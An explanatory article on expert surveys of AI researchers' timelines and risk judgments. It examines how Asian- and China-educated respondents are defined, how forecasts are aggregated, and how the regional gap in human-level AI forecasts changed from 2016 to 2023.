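# What surveys show about Chinese AI researchers' timelines and judgments of catastrophic risk

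## What the surveys ask and whom they count as Chinese

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask when machines will be able to do the work that humans do, and whether that will turn out well or badly for humanity. The largest surveys go out by email to researchers who have recently published at a few leading conferences. Since 2016 these surveys have repeatedly found that researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those who took theirs in North America (30 years against 74 in the 2016 survey). This gap may partly reflect views in China, but the Asian figure groups people by where they went to university, and many of them have since left Asia. Very little of the evidence comes from researchers working in China.

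Chinese researchers' own views matter for practical reasons. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) write in *Wuhan's AI Development* that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese generative model, has made observers abroad reconsider how close China is to artificial general intelligence. Whether researchers there expect human-level AI soon, and whether they think it dangerous, affects whether other governments should prepare for a race, a willing partner in safety agreements, or some of both. Scientists in China also brief officials. Tan (2018), a professor of computer vision, lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI's development and social effects, in a talk published in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Researchers also have some leverage over their employers. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang,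 Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report a 2019 survey of conference authors, few of them based in China, in which 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Timelines and risk judgments

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. Most later work keeps the definition used in the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents leave out tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. They also have to "think feasibility, not adoption", so they forecast when someone could build the machines, not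 when employers will buy them. Finally, they assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who fear a major war should not delay their forecasts because of it.

A smaller share of respondents got a question about jobs instead of tasks. Full automation of labor, or FAOL, is the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that in any line of work "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do it. Researchers expect FAOL much later than HLMI, even though a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the combined 2023 forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. They do not know why the dates are so far apart. One possible reason is that people answering about FAOL first had to date the automation of truck drivers,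 surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to go. A claim that Chinese researchers expect human-level AI by a certain year therefore means little unless the reader knows which question they answered.

Other surveys define the milestone differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from the 2019 survey, which asked when machines would perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier threshold than every task, so it should bring earlier dates. In China, Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, asked about Strong AI (强人工智能), which they use to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence. They define human-level AI as completing every task that humans can and matching human intelligence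 in all respects, with no condition about cost.

A judgment of how risky HLMI would be is separate from a forecast of when it will arrive. In the main risk question of the conference surveys, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). Their answers therefore don't reflect when they expect HLMI or whether they doubt it will ever exist. For example, someone might think that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving this century and that, if it arrived, the chance of an extremely bad outcome would be 50%. That person should put 50% on "extremely bad", even though these beliefs imply at most a 5% chance that HLMI leads to such an outcome this century.

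In 2022 and 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked directly for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, without assuming that HLMI arrives. One version of the question, new in 2023, set a limit of 100 years. Zeng and Sun simply asked whether Strong AI poses existential risks to humans. People who put the risk at 2% and at 60% could both answer yes, so a share of yes answers from China cannot be compared directly with an average probability from an international survey.

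### From three answers to one date

In the conference surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year. The surveys ask a random half of respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). They ask the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). Although both framings should elicit the same beliefs, the fixed-years framing produces later forecasts (in 2023, it put a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far away), so the analysts pool the two halves. Zeng and Sun instead had participants choose among time points, the latest being "after 2120", so there are no individual probability curves to combine.

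To get a forecast for every year from each respondent's three answers, the analysts fit a curve to them. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises smoothly towards 100%. The curve has a shape parameter and a scale parameter, which stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer uses least squares to find the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, while a respondent may believe that HLMI might never come. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered answers of "never" as 100 million years.

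The last step is to average. For each future year the analysts take every respondent's probability for that year and compute the mean. With n respondents, whose curves are F₁ to Fₙ, the aggregate forecast for t years ahead is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year at which this averaged curve reaches 50%. A regional figure comes out of the same procedure, run on the respondents from that region alone.

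The result can surprise, and two invented forecasters are enough to show how. Give each of them an exponential curve, the simplest gamma curve, with the shape fixed at 1. If a forecaster's median is m years, meaning that the curve passes 50% at m, then the probability of HLMI within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). Let the early forecaster have a median of 15 years and the late forecaster a median of 120. The midpoint of their medians is 67.5 years. Their averaged curve, however, reaches 50% when

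2^(−t/15) + 2^(−t/120) = 1

which happens at about 36 years. By then the early forecaster is 81% sure that HLMI has arrived and the late forecaster 19% sure, and the mean of 81 and 19 is 50. At 67.5 years the probabilities are 96% and 32%, and the average already stands at 64%.

The date at which an averaged curve crosses 50% depends on how much forecasters disagree as well as on how early their dates are. The two forecasters with medians of 15 and 120 years have an averaged curve that crosses 50% at about 36 years, which is not close to either median. If both had a median of 67.5 years, the mean of their medians would be the same, but the curve would cross 50% at 67.5 years, about 31 years later. So when the curve for Asian-educated respondents crosses 50% before the curve for North Americans, the typical Asian-educated respondent may hold an earlier date, or the group may contain more people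 with very early dates, or both.

For the last step of the 2019 forecasts, Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's scale numbers, and drew a single curve from those two medians. For the invented pair, this gives exactly 67.5 years, because both shapes are 1 and the median of two scales is their midpoint. The choice of method affects the 50% year far less for the real 2019 sample than for the pair, but the median method gave a steeper curve, which shifts the dates for low and high probabilities.

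### The groups that go by the name of Chinese researchers

The most common proxy for being Chinese is an undergraduate degree from anywhere in Asia. This groups graduates of universities in Delhi and Seoul with graduates of universities in Beijing, wherever they work now. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin and warned that many of their Asian respondents had later studied or worked outside Asia. In 2023, Asian-educated respondents were the largest regional group, with 624 of the HLMI forecasts.

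An undergraduate degree from China is a closer marker of nationality. By this measure, China and the United States had the most respondents in the 2016 survey, enough to plot a separate curve for each. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that classifying people by degree puts up to 20% of them in the wrong country, but they also found that some opinions differed with where people had studied. Among conference authors surveyed in 2019, those with American undergraduate degrees trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and the companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba significantly less than those with Chinese degrees did.

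The international surveys barely reach researchers now working in China, who are probably the people most readers picture when they see the words "Chinese researchers". So few respondents to the 2019 survey did their research in China that Zhang and colleagues dropped them from the comparison of trust in the American and Chinese militaries. An author who left Beijing for a doctorate in California and stayed there counts as China-educated, but may know little about the mood in a Beijing laboratory.

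Students at Chinese universities are a separate population. They are numerous and easy to reach, and some will become researchers. Most have never published at the conferences from which the international surveys draw their samples, so a difference between Chinese students and established authors abroad could come from age or experience as easily as from country.

Zeng and Sun surveyed a mixed Chinese sample. They released their questionnaire publicly in 2021 and circulated it on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Of the 1,032 people who returned valid answers, 14% were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI research and development, or roughly 300 people in all. Another 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other professions. The survey's overall percentages therefore describe a broad Chinese public that includes many scientists, and only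 the breakdowns by profession are evidence about AI researchers.

| Survey and year of fieldwork | Population | Language | Sample size | Group measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015 | Questions published in English | 352 of 1,634 contacted | Degree in Asia; degree in China |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | Questions published in English | 524 of 2,652 contacted; 289 HLMI forecasts | Degree in Asia for forecasts; degree in China for governance questions |
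| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | Anyone reached by a public questionnaire in China | Not stated, probably Chinese | 1,032 valid answers | Mixed Chinese sample, including students |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Questions published in English | 738 (17% of those contacted); 461 HLMI forecasts | Degree in Asia |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2022 authors at five conferences and one journal | Questions published in English | 2,778 (15% of those contacted); 1,714 HLMI forecasts | Degree in Asia |

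Respondents in the conference surveys got random subsets of the questions, so the number who answered any one question is usually well below the total, and a regional breakdown reduces it further. For 2019, the governance paper gives the number of people contacted as 3,030 instead of 2,652 because it includes people from the 2016 survey whom the team contacted again. The newest survey in the table closed in October 2023, so none of these forecasts can reflect what researchers have seen AI do since then.

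The best-known expert surveys from before 2016 don't show what Chinese researchers thought. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The people surveyed were participants in a conference in Thessaloniki and two in Oxford, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, many of them American. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents about their expertise and home discipline but not their country. They also used a weaker definition of HLMI, a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The earlier polls they review were mostly smaller: 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, 21 participants at a conference in 2009 and 35 at another in 2011.

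## The 2016 survey that found a gap between Asia and North America

The next large survey took place in May and June 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, academics at Oxford and Yale. They did find out where their respondents came from, though apparently not by asking them. They posted a preprint of the results in 2017 and published the journal version in July 2018.

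### How the team ran it

The team emailed 1,634 NIPS and ICML authors, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. It offered a financial reward. According to the questionnaire's closing page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI), every tenth person would receive $250. The questionnaire was online and in English, and the team estimated that it would take 12 minutes.

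The last of the three dates in the fixed-years framing of the HLMI question was 40 years away instead of the intended 50, which AI Impacts attributes to a typo. The typo affected all regions alike, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

The printed questionnaire has a short page of personal questions about whether respondents work in industry or academia, their research areas, and how much thought they have given to HLMI. It has no questions about nationality, current country or place of study. Grace and colleagues gathered demographic data from public sources such as academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They could not find the region where about 8% of respondents had studied as undergraduates.

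### Thirty years and seventy-four

Taking all the HLMI answers together, the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. (According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey gave almost the same 50% date, 2060.)

Grace and colleagues drew a separate averaged curve for each region. The curve reached 50% after 30 years (2046) for the 68 respondents with Asian degrees and after 74 years (2090) for the 64 with North American degrees. Another 58 respondents had European degrees, and 21 had degrees from elsewhere. The paper plots a curve for Europe but doesn't state the date when it reaches 50%, so any exact European figure in circulation is an estimate read off the graph.

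These groups are small. The often-repeated 30-year figure comes from fewer than 70 people, each of whom gave three numbers.

The paper also has curves for the four countries where the most respondents had been undergraduates: the United States (53 people), China (36), India (20) and France (16). The Chinese curve reached 50% after 28 years and the American one after 76. Grace and colleagues call these figures medians, but according to the appendix, they come from the averaged curves. The 28 years is therefore when the pooled forecast of China-educated respondents reaches 50%, rather than the middle answer of the 36.

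If the regional and national curves cover the same people, graduates of Chinese universities made up slightly more than half of the Asian group (36 of 68), and Indian graduates most of the rest. The Asian figure is therefore a better guide to China-educated researchers than a reader might expect from its label. The whole group reached 50% at 30 years and the graduates of Chinese universities at 28, so the other 32 people must have been below 50% at 30 years, though probably only a little. Averaged curves like these tend to rise slowly around the middle, so the others probably reached 50% soon afterwards. The early date was therefore not limited to people who had studied in China.

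### Does the gap survive a statistical test?

Two averaged curves can be far apart for reasons that have little to do with region. One group might be younger, for example, or more of its members might by chance have seen the framing that produces earlier dates. Grace and colleagues checked for this with a robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying answers. They tested how the logarithm of the median of each respondent's fitted curve varied with region, gender, number of citations, years since starting a PhD, and which of the two framings the person had seen.

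Region mattered far more than anything else they tested. With Asia as the baseline, the coefficient for North America was 1.05, with a standard error of 0.21 and a p-value that rounds to zero at five decimal places. The logarithm has to be the natural one, since in base 10 the intercept of 3.65 would mean a baseline of more than 4,000 years. A coefficient of 1.05 therefore means that the medians of North American-educated respondents were typically

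e^1.05 ≈ 2.9

times as far away as those of Asian-educated respondents with the same values on the other factors. The standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 4.3 times. That is wide, but it does not come close to 1, which would mean no difference.

The European coefficient was 0.52, which puts the European median about 1.7 times as far away as the Asian baseline (p = 0.016). This is the closest the paper comes to giving a European figure, and it places Europe between Asia and North America. Respondents from the Middle East and the remaining regions had slightly earlier medians than the Asian group, but there were so few of them that the differences could easily be chance. The survey therefore shows unusually late forecasts among North Americans, and to a lesser degree Europeans, rather than unusually early ones among Asians.

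Gender, citations and seniority did not predict the forecasts (all p > 0.4), but framing did, with medians about 29% earlier in the fixed-probabilities framing (p = 0.044). The regression included both framing and region, so an uneven split of the two framings between the regions cannot explain the gap.

The regression has no terms for research area, industry versus academia, or the country where a respondent was working in 2016, and these might explain the gap. If Asian-educated authors were more likely to work in a fast-moving subfield, for example, the region coefficient would reflect that difference. The test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it does not show that Asian universities, or anything else about Asia, caused it.

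Grace and colleagues also compared the gap with differences between types of expert. A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked an almost identical HLMI question, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts. The machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave 2057. They describe the difference between their result and Walsh's as tiny next to the one between Asians and North Americans. These differences are not fully comparable, because 2057 is a plain median of the answers in one framing, while the regional figures of 30 and 74 years come from averaged curves, as Grace (2017) explains in *Some survey results!*. Still, the plain medians differ by only eight years across the three groups of experts, and the choice of method could produce the whole 44-year gap only if the answers were very unusual.

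### Forecasts for single jobs

Grace and colleagues also break down by region the forecasts for full automation of labor and for the four occupations that the questionnaire asked about before it. The figures below are the number of years from 2016 until each has a 50% chance of being reached, with the HLMI result added for comparison.

| Question | Asian degree | European degree | North American degree | North America minus Asia |
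|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | Not printed | 74 | 44 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |

Grace and colleagues point out that the Asian date is earlier than the North American one for every job. For truck drivers, though, the difference is about five months. The relative gap also varies. North American-educated respondents put the automation of retail sales twice as far away as Asian-educated respondents did, but the automation of AI research only 13% further. They put HLMI about 2.5 times as far away, the largest ratio in the table. So respondents from the two regions nearly agreed about truck driving, whose automation was already in the news, and disagreed most about HLMI, the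 broadest and most abstract question.

European-educated respondents no longer fall in the middle on these questions. They gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons but the earliest for AI researchers, 29 years before the Asian group. Only a minority of the sample answered these questions and the paper does not give the regional numbers, so some of the unevenness may well be noise.

The dates for AI researchers are hard to reconcile with the HLMI result. AI research consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do it by the time HLMI arrives. Yet Asian-educated respondents who got the HLMI question gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who got the jobs question put AI research alone at 109 years. Different people answered the two questions, but the team had assigned them at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Among Asian-educated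 respondents, moving from "every task" to "all occupations" pushed the date back by 74 years, which is more than the 44 years between Asia and North America on the HLMI question. Among North Americans, the shift was even larger, at about 95 years. A reader could therefore cite this survey to show either that Asian-educated researchers expected human-level AI within a generation or that they expected it after 2100.

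That weakens the case for treating 30 years as a belief these researchers would act on. It casts less doubt on the finding that the Asian-educated group gave earlier forecasts, because that group was earlier under both wordings.

The paper has no regional breakdown for the survey's 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, or for the question about good and bad outcomes. The published 2016 results therefore don't show whether respondents educated in Asia were more or less worried about HLMI than the others.

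### What 44 years means for a typical researcher

The 44 years is the distance between the two regions' averaged curves where they reach 50%, and it could be quite different at 10% or 25%. It also depends on the mix of people in each group, as it did for the invented pair with medians of 15 and 120 years. The averaged curves therefore don't show that individual researchers from the two regions have forecasts 44 years apart.

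A second invented case shows how much the mix can do to a gap between groups. Suppose there are only two kinds of forecaster, again with exponential curves. Early forecasters have a median of 15 years and late forecasters a median of 150. If a share s of a group is early, the group's averaged curve reaches 50% at the time t for which

s · 2^(−t/15) + (1 − s) · 2^(−t/150) = 1/2

The solution is about 30 years when 60% of a group are early forecasters and about 74 years when 31% are. Two groups made up of the same two kinds of people can therefore reproduce the whole gap, even though nobody in either group has a median near 30 or 74 years. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the first group has the earlier date in about 41% of pairs, the two have the same date in 46%, and the person from the second group has the earlier date in 12%.

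The regression is better evidence than the curves about the actual respondents, who did not fall into two distinct types. It used each person's own median, so it supports the claim that Asian-educated respondents tended to give earlier dates, by a factor of between two and four. Many North American-educated respondents could still have given earlier dates than many Asian-educated ones. We can't tell how many from the paper, because it does not show the spread of individual medians within each region or give a plain median for either.

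Respondents seem not to have known how much their predictions differed. The survey asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and Grace reports that more than half chose "not much". Presumably many of those people had given dates decades apart.

### From a degree in Asia to "Asian researchers"

When the preprint came out, Grace carefully described the result as a difference between researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America. She added that the aggregate forecast was "basically a mean". The paper's wording is looser. Its abstract contrasts "Asian respondents" with North Americans, and the relevant section is headed "Asians Expect HLMI 44 Years Before North Americans". The warning about the undergraduate proxy appears only in the last sentence of that section, so someone who read only the abstract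 and headings would miss it.

Many people learned of the result secondhand. The paper by Grace and colleagues ranked 16th in the 2017 list of most-discussed articles from Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, and the BBC, *Newsweek*, *New Scientist* and *The Economist* all covered it. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists more than 20 outlets and blogs and includes the regional difference among the details they often emphasized. Tech Xplore, a science news site, gave that difference special attention. A few writers, including those at The Register, a technology news site, and the blog Slate Star Codex, noted the disagreement among individuals instead.

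In that list AI Impacts describes the finding as a difference between "Asian and North American estimates". This wording leaves out the undergraduate degree, which makes the finding sound as if it came from laboratories in Asia. A researcher with an American undergraduate degree who worked at a company laboratory in Beijing would have counted as North American. The academic websites and LinkedIn profiles that the team consulted would often have given a current employer, but the paper has no forecast grouped by where people worked. For China, the 2016 survey shows at most that 36 machine learning authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees, living in unknown proportions in China and abroad, had a pooled forecast that reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2044.

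## Whether later international surveys found the same gap

Researchers have published three more surveys of conference authors, carried out in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In all three, respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees expected human-level AI sooner than those with North American ones. The gap looks smaller than the 44 years found in 2016, but none of the later papers reports it in the same way, so it takes some work to tell how much it has really shrunk.

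### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey, ran the next one with five colleagues in September and October 2019. A technical error left some questions out of part of the survey, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. Of the 524 people who replied, 296 gave forecasts that the team could analyze. Most of the others had skipped the forecasting questions.

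In the combined forecast, human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues applied their own median method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058. It is a little odd that the date had barely changed, because the 2019 question set an easier threshold. Either respondents had become slightly more cautious about progress, or they didn't pay much attention to the definition.

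The team also asked all 352 of the 2016 respondents about HLMI again, in the original wording. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them gave forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. The 50% date for these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, but in such a small group this could easily be chance. Tests of the two framings gave different results, with a p-value of 0.03 for fixed years and 0.86 for fixed probabilities. Only 14% of the 84, about a dozen people, had studied in Asia, which is too few to show whether Asian-educated researchers had changed their minds.

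For region, Zhang and colleagues report a regression coefficient instead of a pair of dates. Like the 2016 regression, theirs predicted the logarithm of the number of years until each person's forecast reached 50%. Allowing for gender and years since graduation, the coefficient for an Asian degree compared with a North American one was −0.472, with a standard error of 0.229. The text of the paper describes Asian-educated respondents' timelines as 49% shorter. This appears to be the coefficient from the paper's largest model, −0.495, read as a percentage (the text also turns a framing coefficient of −0.570 into 57%). That shortcut only works for small coefficients. The proper conversion of −0.472 is

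e^(−0.472) ≈ 0.62

so the dates of Asian-educated respondents were typically about 38% closer. Put the other way round, North American-educated respondents gave dates about 1.6 times as far away.

The equivalent factor in 2016 was 2.9. The 95% ranges overlap (1.0 to 2.5 in 2019, 1.9 to 4.3 in 2016), and the difference between the two coefficients is just short of significant at the 5% level. The gap may have narrowed in those three years, or the two samples may have differed by chance. The easier definition could also have contributed.

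Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites their regional result to mention that it would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their largest model has more than a dozen predictors, and even if none of them mattered, about one in twenty would look significant. With that many tests, Holm's correction requires a p-value much smaller than the one for region, which is about 0.04. The 2019 result is therefore weak on its own, but it is more convincing as a repeat of the 2016 finding, because checking only that finding would have taken one test instead of a dozen.

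### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

The 2022 survey is a better check because its questions were nearly the same as those of 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as a rerun and points out that the 2019 team had reworded or altered many questions. It ran from June 12 to August 3. The team wrote to only half of the eligible authors because it was sharing the email addresses with another survey. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. (The first report said 2059, before small changes to the code and data cleaning.)

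The 2023 survey took place in October, after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. The team added four publication venues and paid respondents $50 each. The 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 10% date moved from 2029 to 2027, and the date for full automation of labor from 2164 to 2116.

The new venues don't explain this shift. Grace and colleagues found that HLMI forecasts differed by only about three months between respondents who had published at the two original conferences and those who had not. They also tested the shift among people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, using a method that sets aside the most extreme answers, and estimated it at 12.5 years, with a 95% range of 7.6 to 17.4.

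Grace and colleagues write that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with Asian degrees expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with North American degrees. They don't say how large the gap was in 2022. For 2023 they plot separate curves for respondents who had studied in Asia (624 people), Europe (499), North America (414) and elsewhere (72). The Asian group's forecasts are the earliest, but the paper doesn't give the year in which any curve reaches 50%. The only figure it gives is that Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined.

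The 2023 groups are six to nine times as large as the corresponding 2016 groups, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference. Region also stands out among the characteristics the team examined. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts.

### From 44 years to 11

The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America, while the 11-year gap in 2023 was between Asia and all other regions combined, so comparing them doesn't establish that the gap shrank by three quarters. Europeans made up about half of the combined group in 2023. Their HLMI forecasts had fallen between the Asian and North American ones in 2016, and if the same was true in 2023, including them would make the gap look smaller.

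The printed figures allow a rough estimate of what the 2016 gap would have been if Grace and colleagues had measured it in the 2023 way. The curve for the whole 2016 sample reached 50% after 45 years. The curve for Asian-educated respondents, who were about 32% of those whose region the team knew, reached it after 30. Suppose that each group's curve is exponential, as for the invented forecasters earlier. After 45 years the Asian curve would then be at 65%, and for the whole sample to average 50%, everyone else must have been at about 43%:

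0.32 × 65% + 0.68 × 43% ≈ 50%

A curve that is at 43% after 45 years reaches 50% after about 55 years. In 2016, Asian-educated respondents therefore reached 50% about 25 years earlier than everyone else combined, compared with 44 years earlier than North Americans.

Most of the remaining fall in the gap, from 25 years to 11, probably happened because both groups' dates moved closer. In 2023 the whole sample's forecast reached 50% after 24 years, and 39% of respondents with a known region had studied in Asia. With an 11-year gap, the same method puts the date for those who studied in Asia about 18 years away (2041) and the date for everyone else about 29 years away (2052). The second date was about 1.6 times as far away as the first, compared with about 1.8 times in 2016. If the ratio had stayed the same, the gap in 2023 would have been about 14 years.

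The gap seems to have shrunk by 33 years. Roughly 19 of those years come from changing the comparison group and 11 from the shorter horizon, which leaves about three that might reflect the two groups coming to agree more. These are estimates that assume exponential curves. The true curves are surely not exponential, but a much flatter curve gives nearly the same dates.

| Survey | Overall 50% date for HLMI | Groups compared | Regional difference |
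|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Asia and North America | 44 years; North American dates typically 2.9 times as far away |
| 2019 | 2060 (easier definition, median method) | Asia and North America | North American dates typically 1.6 times as far away |
| 2022 | 2060 | Asia and North America | Asia significantly sooner; size not given |
| 2023 | 2047 | Asia and all other regions combined | 11 years |

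If Europeans were again in the middle, the 2023 gap between Asia and North America was larger than 11 years. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymized answers on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, released code for analysing them. If the public file records where people studied, someone could calculate the exact gap in an afternoon.

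Adamczewski's reanalysis also shows that 11 years is small compared with the disagreement among individuals. Asked in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median answer of 20, but about 15% said 7 or less and about 15% said 50 or more. Knowing where a researcher studied would therefore do little to narrow down their forecast.

The overall date also depends on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski combined the HLMI and full-automation answers and took medians instead of means, which moved the 50% year from 2047 to 2073. Replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass exactly through each person's three answers made hardly any difference. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the curve instead of only the year with a 50% chance. This would also help with regional comparisons.

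### What has happened since the 2023 survey

These answers are now more than three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, dated October 31, 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon", so the latest published regional comparison in the series is the one from October 2023. More recent panels group people differently. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* collected new forecasts of artificial general intelligence from AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public.

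In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could routinely devise and prove theorems good enough for top journals by 2045. They gave the same chance that AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. The forecast for proving theorems hardly changed from 2022, even though the HLMI date moved by 13 years.

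Within a year, there was an early sign that these dates might be too late. In April 2024 the AI Index, an annual report on AI progress, listed competition-level mathematics as an area where AI still trailed humans. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues point out, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a medal does not directly test either milestone.

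Some newer forecasts of HLMI are much earlier, but they come from people other than the conference authors. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise had a median HLMI date of 2030, 17 years before the conference authors' date. The exercise's definition was easier to meet because it covered only cognitive tasks and set no condition about cost. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Their early dates therefore don't show that conference authors in general have changed their minds.

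### Why this does not show which region forecast better

Fast progress makes forecasts of early dates look good, and Asian-educated respondents gave earlier dates than others did. But the regional gap is in forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, and nobody can check those yet because it has not arrived.

Even the arrival of HLMI would be weak evidence of which group was better at forecasting, because each group gave a spread of probabilities. On exponential curves with the 2016 medians of 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America, the chance of no HLMI in the first ten years was 79% for the Asian-educated group and 91% for the North American-educated group. Its absence by 2026 therefore slightly favors the North American-educated group, by about 1.15 to 1. Arrival in 2028 would favor the Asian-educated group, but only by about 2 to 1, since the probability of arrival that year is roughly 1.8%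 on the Asian curve and 0.8% on the North American one.

The published papers do not break down mathematics forecasts by region, although forecasts of such narrower milestones might be more useful because many come due sooner. Zhang and colleagues found no link in their 2019 sample between each person's HLMI forecast and that person's forecasts for narrower milestones (p = 0.70 in one version of the test and 0.79 in another). So the early HLMI dates of Asian-educated respondents don't show that they also gave early dates for proving theorems, or how well they forecast mathematics.

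Earlier milestones also show that researchers' forecasts can be too early or too late. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and Zhang and colleagues count that milestone as achieved in March 2020. The same respondents expected beating the best human players at Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI reached, by about 2020, but AI had not done it when Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were. A group that gave early dates for everything would have seemed accurate on Atari but not on Angry Birds.

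There is some evidence that people with short timelines can forecast well over a year or so. The AI Futures Project reports that the combined forecasts from the 2025 exercise were about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue growth. Experts in general have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including one in mathematics. These results lend mild support to the early dates some respondents gave in 2016 or 2023, wherever they studied. Comparing the regions would require sorting the individual milestone forecasts from those surveys by place of study and scoring them against what AI has done since.

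## How risk judgments differ by region in international surveys

Published survey answers only weakly suggest that Asian-educated researchers, who expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, also fear it more. On direct questions about human extinction in the 2023 survey, respondents with Asian degrees gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those with North American or European degrees. But when respondents divided 100% among good and bad outcomes, the Asian-educated group's median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as everyone else's, and its median for "extremely good" was higher. Grace and colleagues report these figures for Asia as a whole, not for China separately.

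### Extinction risk in the 2022 and 2023 surveys

A total of 2,704 researchers answered the main risk question in 2023. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave much larger numbers. About 38% gave at least 10%. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

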